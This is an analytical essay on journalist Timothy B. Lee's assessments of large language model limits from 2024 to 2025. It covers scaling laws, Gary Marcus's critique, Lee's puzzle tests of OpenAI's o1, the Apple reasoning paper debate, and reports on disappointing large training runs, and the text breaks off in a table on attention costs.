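# Timothy B. Lee on the limits of large language models, 2024–2025

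## Lee, Gary Marcus and the dispute over scaling before September 2024

Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who writes *Understanding AI*, a newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and what it means for business, law and the economy. In 2024 and 2025 he tried most of the major new chatbots and reviewed them. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. In his reviews, he returned repeatedly to the question of whether the models would keep getting better as companies made them bigger. The best-known person to argue that they would not was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, who had been writing about the limits of neural networks for about three decades.

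Lee earned a master's degree in computer science from Princeton in 2010, according to *About Me*. He reported for Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox, wrote an economics newsletter for 18 months, and started *Understanding AI* in the spring of 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-4. In his launch post, *Let's learn about AI together*, he wrote that ChatGPT had surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants had. He accepted the common complaints that such models were bad at math and logic, unreliable about facts and limited in memory, but still called the progress of the previous few years "stunning". In *I started a newsletter about AI*, published in Full Stack Economics, he was more reserved about the economy, expecting AI to affect mostly information work, as the internet had, and to have little effect on houses, restaurant meals and haircuts.

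Lee wrote long explainers of the technology and tested each new model on his own set of puzzles, which he later called "quirky homebrew problems" in Lee (2025), *I spent time testing Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, and o3*. Several of them appear in Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, from September 2024. They include whether 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters, whether 9.9 is more than 9.11, whether 20 pairs of six-sided dice can add up to 250 (the maximum is 240), and whether a car full of helium will float away. Because he reused problems across reviews, he could compare models on something other than their makers' benchmarks. But a few puzzles run by one person cannot show which of two similarly capable models is better, and a puzzle that appears in a newsletter may end up in the next model's training data.

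### What scaling meant

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network is given ordinary text and guesses what comes next. *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, a 2023 explainer by Lee and the cognitive scientist Sean Trott, gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and", where the right guess is "sugar". The parameters start out essentially random, so the first guesses are useless. After each guess, an algorithm works backward through the network and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. The guesses become good after hundreds of billions of words.

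The network predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, and windows were growing fast in this period. Google's Gemini 1.5, announced in February 2024, could handle a million tokens. The programmer Simon Willison put that at nearly eight times GPT-4 Turbo's window.

Scaling means making a model better by using more parameters, more data and more computing power. OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that performance followed a power law in all three ingredients, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. In its simplest form the law is

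error = a × C^(−b)

where C is computing power and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same fraction, 10^(−b). If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would remove about 11 percent of the error, and the next 11 percent would cost ten times more again.

This law predicts diminishing returns, so someone who reports them may mean that each improvement takes a larger increase in scale, as expected, or that new models are doing worse than the law predicts, which would be a more important finding. The law also describes only how well a model predicts text. Whether better prediction brings better reasoning is a separate question, and the evidence on it in 2023 was encouraging but not conclusive. Lee and Trott cite tests of whether a model can work out what a person in a story wrongly believes. GPT-1 and GPT-2 failed,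 the first GPT-3 got almost 40 percent right, a later version about 90 percent, and GPT-4 about 95 percent. They also warn that small changes to the task made GPT-3 do much worse.

Lee recalled in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* that GPT-4 was about ten times larger than the model behind the original ChatGPT and clearly better, so people widely assumed that a still larger GPT-5 would soon bring a similar jump.

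### Marcus's case

Marcus's objection is older than LLMs. In "Not on the Best Path", an interview with Leah Hoffmann of *Communications of the ACM*, he returned to an experiment he published in 1998. He trained small neural networks to copy numbers, giving them only even numbers in binary, which all end in 0. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones, which end in 1. Marcus concluded that the networks could fill in gaps between their examples but could not extend a rule beyond them, and he thinks today's much larger networks have the same defect. He points to river-crossing puzzles, where chatbots give something like the standard solution with absurd steps mixed in. He believes the models have no real representation of what a man or a boat is.

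Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020, drawing on roughly 150 examples. They grouped its failures into categories such as physical, biological and social reasoning. One prompt described a lawyer whose suit is stained and who owns a clean, stylish bathing suit. In 2022, a newer version of GPT-3 still went along with wearing the bathing suit to court and suggested ways to justify it to the judge. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus attributed such failures to "a lack of cognitive models of the world". He argued that more text improves pattern matching but does not supply those models. He favors a hybrid that combines neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI.

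Marcus added a forecast in March 2022, in an essay titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He wrote that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument", a phrase he quoted again in Fortune (2025). The first, he argued, was that the measures that had improved with scale were the wrong ones. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, he wrote in *GPT-4o hot take* that each day without a GPT-5-level model from any company was further evidence of diminishing returns.

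Marcus argues that large language models have no model of the world and that their progress will stall. He presents these claims as one argument, and his critics have mostly attacked the first by pointing to failures of his forecast. But the claims are separate, because a system with no model of the world might keep improving for years, while one with an excellent model might stall because its developers ran out of data.

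### The reply, and Marcus's answer

The blogger Scott Alexander was the most careful of those critics. His 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* described a cycle in which a company releases a model and Marcus shows that it fails at trivial tasks, which he says need true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and Marcus finds slightly harder ones. As evidence, Alexander cited Marcus's January 2020 list of questions that GPT-2 got wrong, most of which later models got right. Once GPT-4 was out, people could say much the same about the GPT-3 list.

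Marcus agreed that the probability of a right answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he and Davis had two fair complaints about how progress was being measured. First, a test that includes only old failures can show improvement but not decline. Alexander had put six questions that the original GPT-3 had missed to a newer version, which got four clearly right. When Davis reran the full 2020 set, he found more modest gains and some answers that had got worse. Second, nobody outside the companies could check whether the published examples were in the training data. In December 2024, Marcus was still arguing, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that a model that gets the published example right may still fail on the general class of problem. This was his central point, and he wrote that none of the classes he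 and Davis had listed had been "remotely robustly solved".

The distinction is sound but needs a test. The natural one is to write new problems of the same type for each new model and see whether the error rate falls. If it does, as Marcus's own concession suggests it did for a while, then scale was improving performance on the whole class of problems as well as on the original examples. His remaining claim would be that the error rate will never get low enough for the models to be trusted. That claim is serious, but narrower than "zero qualitative change", his summary of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

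Alexander challenged this point in his second post on Astral Codex Ten. He asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20 percent of all the reasoning problems one might set a human and GPT-3 could solve 40 percent, a later GPT should not reach 100. He did not see how Marcus could rule this out, since Marcus named no kind of problem that such models would never solve. He also doubted that a world model is a separate part that a mind either has or lacks. He gave Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent to GPT-3's 63, yet nobody thinks a five-year-old is missing a component. He suggested that pattern matching might gradually deepen until it could be called a world model. He put his confidence in this at close to 50-50, and objected mainly that Marcus treated the question as settled.

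Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day. Alexander turned it down because he expected the same result, so the bet could not have settled their disagreement. Alexander's forecast was more useful. He gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. Marcus described his own test, which dates from 2014, to Hoffmann. It requires an AI system to watch a new movie and explain why the characters act as they do and why a line is funny, as reliably as an average viewer.

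### Lee's guess of December 2023

Web searches turn up no direct exchange between Lee and Marcus in posts, podcasts or interviews, though they may have traded remarks on social media. Their published positions are closer than the tone of their newsletters suggests. Lee describes the mechanism much as Marcus does. He wrote in September 2024 that when an LLM seems to reason, it is recognizing patterns of text from its training, and that "2" and "4" are to it just tokens like "cat". But Marcus treats the errors as evidence about what is going on inside the model, while Lee and Trott thought the argument over true understanding might be impossible to resolve. They preferred to ask whether a model consistently gets the right answer once researchers have excluded other explanations, such as having seen the questions before. That approach makes it easier to change one's mind when a new model comes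 out.

Lee's own doubts about scaling date from the release of Google's Gemini 1.0 on December 6, 2023. The public could try only the midrange version, Gemini Pro, which he rated roughly level with GPT-3.5. The top version, Ultra, was due in the new year, and Google's own benchmarks put it only slightly ahead of GPT-4. This puzzled him, because if any company could match OpenAI it should have been Google. Either Google had fumbled, he reasoned, or the standard design was "starting to run out of steam". Lee (2023), in *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, then offered what he stressed was only a guess. It has two parts:

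- the industry was beginning to run into "diminishing returns to scaling up conventional LLMs";
- getting much beyond the current models might take "significant changes", so that they could better handle "long, complex inputs" and "reason more effectively about abstract concepts".

The first part is a claim about a trend, and checking it requires knowing both how much bigger and how much better the new model was. Lee knew only how much better. Google's 62-page white paper had four paragraphs on the model's architecture, which revealed little except that Gemini used the transformer, the neural network design behind most LLMs. If Ultra was about the size of GPT-4, the scaling laws would predict a near tie. Others drew conflicting conclusions from the same release. In an article on whether LLMs had reached their limits, The Decoder reported that Bill Gates thought they had, while Google's chief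 executive, Sundar Pichai, insisted that the scaling laws would continue to work.

The second part is about remedies, and it could turn out right even if the first was wrong. Lee did not say what would make an LLM unconventional, or whether a new way of training the same transformer would count as a significant change. He had discussed the "architecture" just before the guess, which suggests that he had the design in mind. But he did not say so explicitly, and much of the later argument over whether he was right depends on how one reads the guess.

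Over the following months the reviews seemed to bear him out. Gemini 1.0 Ultra lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo on his tests. In March 2024 he reported in Understanding AI's *Claude 3* that Anthropic's Claude 3 was too close to GPT-4 on the same challenges to pick a winner. Anthropic's figures were also close, with Claude 3 scoring 86.8 percent and GPT-4 scoring 86.4 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Reviews of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini Pro 1.5, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 followed. In September 2024, Lee said he liked some of these models better than others but considered none more than an incremental improvement on the original GPT-4. He was contrasting them with OpenAI's new o1, which he thought was a larger advance.

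The verdict is hard to fault as a description of what users could get, but it is weaker evidence about scaling than it looks. Some of what Lee saw was rivals catching up. Willison (2024) noted in *27th March 2024* that this had taken them a year. While several companies are reaching the same level, it looks much as if progress has stopped there. Lee later wrote that OpenAI's new models were widely believed to be not much larger than GPT-4, and possibly smaller. If so, nobody outside the labs had yet seen what a much larger model could do, and the absence of a GPT-5 could mean either that a big training run had disappointed or that no company had finished one.

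## What Lee found when he tested OpenAI's o1, September 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper model, o1-mini. Both came out of a project on difficult math problems that was called Q* when Reuters first reported it in November 2023. Lee tried the models within about a week. He wrote in Understanding AI that o1-preview solved every text puzzle from his earlier reviews, and he called it "easily the biggest jump in reasoning capabilities since the original GPT-4".

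o1 was the first widely used reasoning model, meaning an LLM that learns in training to work through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. Much of Lee's article explains why this took a new kind of training.

### Why long chains of thought go wrong

The written steps are called a chain of thought. Lee's example is the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. That exact string probably never occurs in the training data, so an LLM cannot recall the answer. But the data probably contain 2+5=7, 7+4=11 and so on. If the model writes out one small sum at a time, each step is one it has probably seen in training, and the last line gives 6. Researchers had known since 2022 that this helps, and by 2024 most models did it on hard problems without being asked.

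Conventional LLMs learn by imitation, reproducing examples token by token, and their mistakes accumulate. Lee illustrated this with an example from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. In 2009, graduate student Stéphane Ross trained a neural network to play a racing game by copying his driving. Ross drove well, so the network had plenty of examples of a car in the middle of the track and almost none of a car heading off it. After a small swerve, the car was in a position the network had few examples of, so the network made a worse mistake, and the car was soon off the road.

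For a chain of n steps with a chance e of a mistake at each one,

chance of success = (1 − e)^n

With Lee's figures of a 2 percent error rate and 50 steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. At 200 steps, it would be under 2 percent. This calculation counts any mistake as failure of the whole task, so a model can do better either by making fewer mistakes or by fixing them, though Ross's network had no examples of fixing them.

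Imitation also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently from the training example. If the example reads "2+2=4", then "Two and two make four" counts as an error just as "2+2=5" does, and much of the training goes into matching the example's wording. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a whole response according to whether it reached the right answer. The model can phrase the steps in any way, and a response that makes a mistake and corrects it earns the same reward as one that makes none.

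In reinforcement learning, a model that almost never gets the right answer almost never earns a reward, so developers start with imitation and switch once the model succeeds some of the time. Reinforcement learning also requires a way to judge answers. DeepMind's AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine who won. OpenAI concentrated on math and programming, where software can often generate new problems with an answer key, which isn't possible for poems. Lee suspected that this was why o1 seemed no better than its rivals at reasoning about language. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), is consistent with his suspicion. It reported that human graders strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in math, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement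 learning and with more time spent on each answer, so companies now had something to scale besides pretraining.

Lee's account of why the written steps help now looks incomplete. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes two experiments. In one, from 2024, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. In the other, from 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones without hurting its performance on a formal reasoning task. A chain of thought may therefore help a model without being a record of how it got the answer.

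### Seating plans and marbles

Lee's old puzzles were now too easy, so he turned to harder ones. In one, 15 wedding guests must sit at five tables of three, and eight of them refuse to sit with certain others. GPT-4o filled three tables, but Henry, Louise and Margaret still needed seats, no two of them could share a table, and only two tables were left. It needed to go back and move people, but it broke the rules to fill the last two tables. After 35 seconds, o1 gave a plan that satisfied everyone. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, and in that summary o1 went back to Table 4 because of a problem at Table 5.

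Lee called the problem NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it as the number of guests grows. But with 15 guests there are only about 1.4 million seating plans, and an ordinary program can check them all quickly. The result is interesting because o1 backtracked while working on the problem.

The marble problem is a better test. Lee used a script to generate stories in which people put marbles into colored jars, take some out, or move half of one jar's marbles to another. The model has to work out how many marbles end up in each jar. GPT-4o could handle about 50 steps but made errors at 70. The o1 models could handle up to 200 and made many mistakes at 250. All of them kept a running tally, and no single step gets harder as the story grows. The script writes new stories, so the models cannot have memorized them. Lee could also vary the length, which let him measure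 how many steps each model could handle rather than just whether it passed.

By the formula above, handling four times as many steps requires cutting the error rate per step to about a quarter. If handling a story means getting it right half the time, the rate fell from about 1.4 percent to 0.35 percent. This estimate is rough because Lee did not say how many stories he ran at each length. A reader who commented on the article had found something similar with long multiplication. GPT-4o could multiply two-digit and sometimes three-digit numbers, which takes four or nine single-digit products, while o1 could usually multiply five-digit numbers, which takes 25.

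Larger tests from the same week mostly support Lee's verdict. On the 2024 AIME, a hard math exam for high school students, OpenAI reported that o1-preview got 45 percent of the questions right on the first try, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o. But Lee's claim that o1 was "head and shoulders above every other LLM on the market" was too strong. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores on puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids. On these, o1-preview scored 21.2 percent and GPT-4o 9 percent, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21 percent in about a tenth of the time o1-preview took.

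### The street grid and the chessboard

Lee found a few prompts that stumped o1. One describes a city with seven north-south streets, from First in the west to Seventh in the east, and seven east-west streets, from A in the north to G in the south. Cars cannot cross Third on A through E, or cross E on Fourth or Fifth. The task is to find the shortest route from Second and B to Fourth and B.

Both o1 and GPT-4o went south on Second to F, east on F to Fourth, and north on Fourth to B. That is ten blocks, and it gets past Third legally, but it then crosses E on Fourth, which the prompt forbids. Lee did not print the right answer. To get past Third, a car has to go down to F, which is four blocks south, and later come four blocks back north. It cannot cross E on Fourth or Fifth, so it has to go as far east as Sixth, four blocks from Second, and then two blocks back west. No legal route can be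 shorter than 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 blocks, and this one is exactly that long:

1. South on Second from B to F (4 blocks)
2. East on F from Second to Sixth (4 blocks)
3. North on Sixth from F to B (4 blocks)
4. West on B from Sixth to Fourth (2 blocks)

Turning west on C or D instead, and finishing on Fourth, takes 14 blocks too.

The chess problem asked for Black's best move after 1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nf6 3. Qg6, when either of two pawns can safely capture White's queen. GPT-4o found the capture. o1-preview proposed taking the queen with the pawn on g7, directly behind it, although pawns capture only diagonally, and then recommended capturing a piece on h6, which was empty. Lee saw the same pattern in other positions. He then gave the models a drawing of the board in text characters. o1-preview suggested another illegal move, and GPT-4o moved its own queen in front of its king. Lee thought that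 might be a good move, but it leaves White's queen uncaptured.

Lee guessed that GPT-4o was matching the sequence of moves to games in its training data, while o1 tried to analyze the board and did it badly. He thought both failures happened because LLMs have no effective way to represent a two-dimensional space in a one-dimensional sequence of tokens, and no equivalent of a person's sketch on paper.

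The street grid is weak evidence for this. The prompt explicitly states that cars cannot cross E on Fourth, so o1 could have caught its mistake by checking the route against a list, without a picture of the city. It had done that kind of checking with the wedding guests.

The chess results count even more against his explanation. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* rates models on full games against chess programs and each other. Each model gets the position as text, with a diagram of the board and the list of moves, and forfeits if it makes two illegal moves in a row.

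| Player | Released | Rating | Legal on first try | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
| GPT-4o (later version) | November 2024 | −53 | 83.5% | 211 |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 148 | 92.9% | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | April 2026 | 378 | 97.2% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | September 2026 | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |
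| Bot playing at random | – | 400 | 100% | 2,003 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct came out a year before o1 and does no step-by-step reasoning, yet it plays decent chess with almost no illegal moves. So a model could play legalchess from a sequence of tokens well before Lee wrote. Part of his guess could still be right, since a model that continues a list of moves may well do better than one that analyzes the position incorrectly. The full o1 made fewer illegal moves than GPT-4o on chessbenchllm, the reverse of what Lee saw with o1-preview, though chessbenchllm gives models more help than his prompt did.

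As of late 2026, the best models play like strong club players. Gemini 4's rating is based on only 13 games and could be off by 200 points, but GPT-6 Astra's is more certain. The improvement was very uneven, and in April 2026 GPT-5.5 still played at about the level of the random bot. A high rating also doesn't show how a model plays at that level. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that a chess program has the board built in, whereas researchers have to show that a language model can keep track of it. Because openings and annotated games are widely available online, researchers increasingly test models on altered positions and rules.

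LLMs have done worse on routes and mazes. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports tests in which four LLMs had to find the shortest path through a maze. Their most common mistake was to head straight for the goal and ignore the walls, much as o1 did at E Street. All four did much better when the prompt told them to work out the structure of the maze first. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

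### Apple's paper and the reply

Lee ended his article by arguing that o1 was not "truly general", a phrase he took from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's description of the project's goal. All his puzzles gave the model everything it needed in a short statement, while real work draws on years of accumulated knowledge and often means finding out what is missing. The model got lost in the 250-step marble story even though the story fitted easily into its context window. Lee concluded that the models were "still quite far from human-level intelligence".

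In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a much harsher judgment, based on a test that resembles the marble problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size, with 25 attempts at each size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. That takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks and 255 for eight. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but on larger puzzles the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left. Putting the correct algorithm in the prompt did not help. *The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that current methods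 may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took this as confirmation of his long-standing view that neural networks break down outside their training data. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that artificial general intelligence should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That goal is reasonable, but a person who slips up on move 180 can still reason, so the concession weakens his argument considerably.

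The best-known rebuttal was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the most popular reply "an error-ridden joke", but Lawsen's points are still worth checking one at a time.

Lawsen is right that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, have no solution, and that Apple scored the models as failing them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

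Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. Marcus replied that the models failed at eight disks, well inside the limit. Lawsen accepts this in the revised text and says instead that models cut the list of moves short, quoting an output that does so "to avoid making this too long".

Some arithmetic supports Lawsen. According to Marcus, Claude solved the seven-disk puzzle somewhat less than 80 percent of the time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. Eight disks take twice as many moves, so if Claude slipped at a steady rate per move, as in Lee's formula, its success rate should have dropped only to around 0.8², or 64 percent. Something else must change between seven disks and eight. If Claude gave up on listing every move, that would explain both the sudden drop and the shorter chains of thought.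 It probably does not explain everything. Shojaee and colleagues also recorded the first wrong move, which came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and in a small number of trials they nearly always got it right. Marcus answered that such programs are all over the web and that writing one need not involve understanding it. He is right about this particular puzzle. Apple's result still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not be trusted to carry out a long, exact procedure without using code. Lee had found the same weakness in a test with marbles nine months earlier, but had not concluded that the reasoning was an illusion.

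Newer models may have overcome the problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a training quirk and that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have it. He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to run the tests again. Kambhampati thinks newer models have extended the limit unevenly, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm.

### Mathematics since o1

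In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus summed up his position: LLMs are great on familiar problems and "on anything else they are suspect". Results in mathematics count against that claim. Soon after Apple's paper appeared, reasoning models won gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus and Davis themselves wrote that successful scientists might list such a medal on their CVs for life. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Bubeck, the model used only its chain of thought, without software to check the proof as it went.

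No model can have memorized the solution to an open problem. Kambhampati, whose view is subtler than Marcus's, thinks models combine steps that resemble ones in their training data. A new proof does not refute that, since mathematicians also build proofs from known steps. But if models can solve famous open problems this way, the limitation is much less serious than it sounded in 2025.

These successes are what Lee's account of reinforcement learning would lead us to expect, because they came in a field where answers can be checked. They are less relevant to his worry about messy real-world work, because an Olympiad problem, like his wedding puzzle, fits in a paragraph. The unit distance proof does weaken one part of that worry. Lee said that human workers rely on things they read years ago, but a model working on an open problem can also draw on a great deal of mathematics from its pretraining.

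### How much a few puzzles can show

Lee did not say how many old puzzles o1-preview solved. If there were 20 and it solved them all, its failure rate on similar puzzles could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That calculation assumes a random sample, but Lee had picked many of his puzzles because earlier models got them wrong. Small sets also rank solvers unreliably. When Epoch AI, a research group, gave 20 chess puzzles to five human players, one rated 2265 solved half of them and one rated 2035 solved three quarters, though one of the five ratings came from online play. A model may also get the right answer without the reasoning a puzzle is meant to test. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models solving carefully designed visual puzzles by superficial shortcuts.

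Even a small test can reveal a large difference, such as the increase from about 50 marble steps to 200. Lee's general verdict on o1 was sound mainly because results like that one and OpenAI's exam scores supported it. The exam scores call for some caution, though. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that later models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while people did better, which suggests that the 2024 questions had leaked into training data.

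Lee's street grid and few chess positions cannot show whether o1 failed because it reasoned poorly about space or because it was careless with a list of rules. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes a test designed to distinguish the two. It uses mazes from 3×3 to 30×30 and also asks non-spatial questions about the same maze text, which a model that merely struggles with long prompts will get wrong too.

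## Larger models and longer contexts, November and December 2024

o1 showed that reinforcement learning could improve a model. It left open whether pretraining, the older method, was still paying off. Lee took up that question in November 2024, after a week of news reports that very large training runs had disappointed the companies paying for them. In December he published a series on the limits of the transformer, in which he also argued that the design becomes too expensive when a model has to read very long inputs.

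### Orion and the missing models

Lee based part of his argument on models the companies had not released. OpenAI had gone a year and a half without a GPT-5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no model of that name would appear in 2024. Anthropic had updated its two smaller models, Haiku and Sonnet, but not its largest, Opus. Google had likewise updated its smaller Gemini models but not the largest, Ultra.

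The rest came from leaks, which Lee collected in Understanding AI. The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported much the same and added that a new Gemini model was falling short of Google's hopes and that Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, one OpenAI employee told The Information that Orion was better with language but perhaps no better at coding. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarized the reports, in which anonymous sources at Anthropic said 3.5 Opus was not as good as it should have been for its size and cost.

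Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company in May, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Few people had done more to promote scaling, so the remark got a lot of attention. The Obsolete Newsletter noted that he had a stake in the matter, since his new company had much less money than its rivals.

In December 2023, Lee had guessed that conventional LLMs were beginning to show diminishing returns. He thought this guess had "held up well", and he now suspected that the labs would "continue to be disappointed as they scale up transformer-based models".

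The leaks are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare Orion's improvement with the previous one but not the increases in computing power behind them. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more computing power for each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests that the increase for Orion, which became GPT-4.5, was perhaps tenfold. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase removes about 21 percent of the error and a tenfold increase about 11 percent. OpenAI's staff could have seen about half the usual improvement even if the scaling law held.

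A shortage of data could also explain the disappointment. The scaling laws depend on the training text growing along with the network, and OpenAI employees told The Information that good text was running out. Using text generated by other models instead made the new model too similar to the old ones. In December 2023 Sutskever had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the data situation was "still quite good". A year later he said in a talk that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end", a line Lee used as a heading in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. If a shortage of data was the cause, replacing the transformer would not necessarily help. Lee's forecast was about transformers, but the leaks contained no evidence that the transformer was to blame.

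### The dispute over Claude 3.5 Opus

On December 11 the research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed the reports as fear, uncertainty and doubt. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic had then kept it in-house and used it to improve the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October.

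A large model can teach a smaller one in two ways. It can generate training examples, such as many attempted solutions to a programming task. Software discards the attempts that fail, and the smaller model trains on the rest. The large model can also score the smaller model's answers, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards. The developer then pays to run the large model mostly during training, while the smaller one responds to users.

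Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3.0 Opus, $15 for 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for 3.5 Haiku. If Anthropic could transfer most of 3.5 Opus's knowledge to Sonnet, few customers would pay five times as much for the rest. Lee accepted this reasoning and pointed out that smaller models had been doing surprisingly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten 3.0 Opus on several benchmarks, and Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash had beaten the mid-sized 1.5 Pro.

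Lee thought SemiAnalysis had come closer to confirming the leaks than refuting them. Everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and not released it, and the model could have been both disappointing and useful for training other models. Lee argued that a lab with a dramatically better model would sell it, even at a very high price. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best version of o1, so it evidently believed some people would pay. He inferred that neither Orion nor 3.5 Opus was "that amazing".

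One objection is that the labs were short of chips. Judging by Anthropic's prices, the chips that serve one Opus customer might serve about five Sonnet customers, so Opus has to earn more than Sonnet would on the same chips, not just cover its own costs. A shortage is a good reason to keep a release small and expensive, but a poor reason to release nothing, because a company can raise the price until only a few customers are left. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, said in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that banks and large law firms would pay five or ten times more for critical work.

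A company can sell a model that it also uses to train other models, but customers can then train their own models on its output. Patel and colleagues wrote that open-source developers and Chinese labs caught up quickly partly by training on GPT-4's output, though they did not offer this as Anthropic's reason for holding back Opus. A lab would lose more by letting rivals copy a better model, so this objection seriously weakens Lee's inference.

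In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to contradict SemiAnalysis. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* denies that a larger model had any part in training 3.5 Sonnet, and The Decoder took this as a rejection of the Opus story in *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. But Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the version released in June 2024, while SemiAnalysis was writing about the October version. According to Towards AI, Amodei was still planning in November to release 3.5 Opus, but Anthropic never did.

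A later Anthropic model is a partial test of Lee's reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview* notes that the company did not put the model on general sale. Instead, Anthropic offered it to selected organizations for $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Lee would have expected the high price, but someone judging only by what the public could buy would have missed the leap.

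### The cost of attention

Lee's argument about long inputs does not depend on leaks. Before a transformer produces a token, it compares the latest token with all the earlier ones to find which are relevant. This operation is called attention. The network repeats the comparison in many layers, and within each layer in several parallel units called heads. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so every pair of tokens needs 96 × 96 = 9,216 comparisons. A text of n tokens contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives

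comparisons = 9,216 × n(n − 1)/2

In Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*, Lee calculated this for texts of up to 10,000 tokens. The last row applies the same formula to a billion tokens.

| Tokens | Pairs | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 414,720 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 45.6 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4.6 billion |
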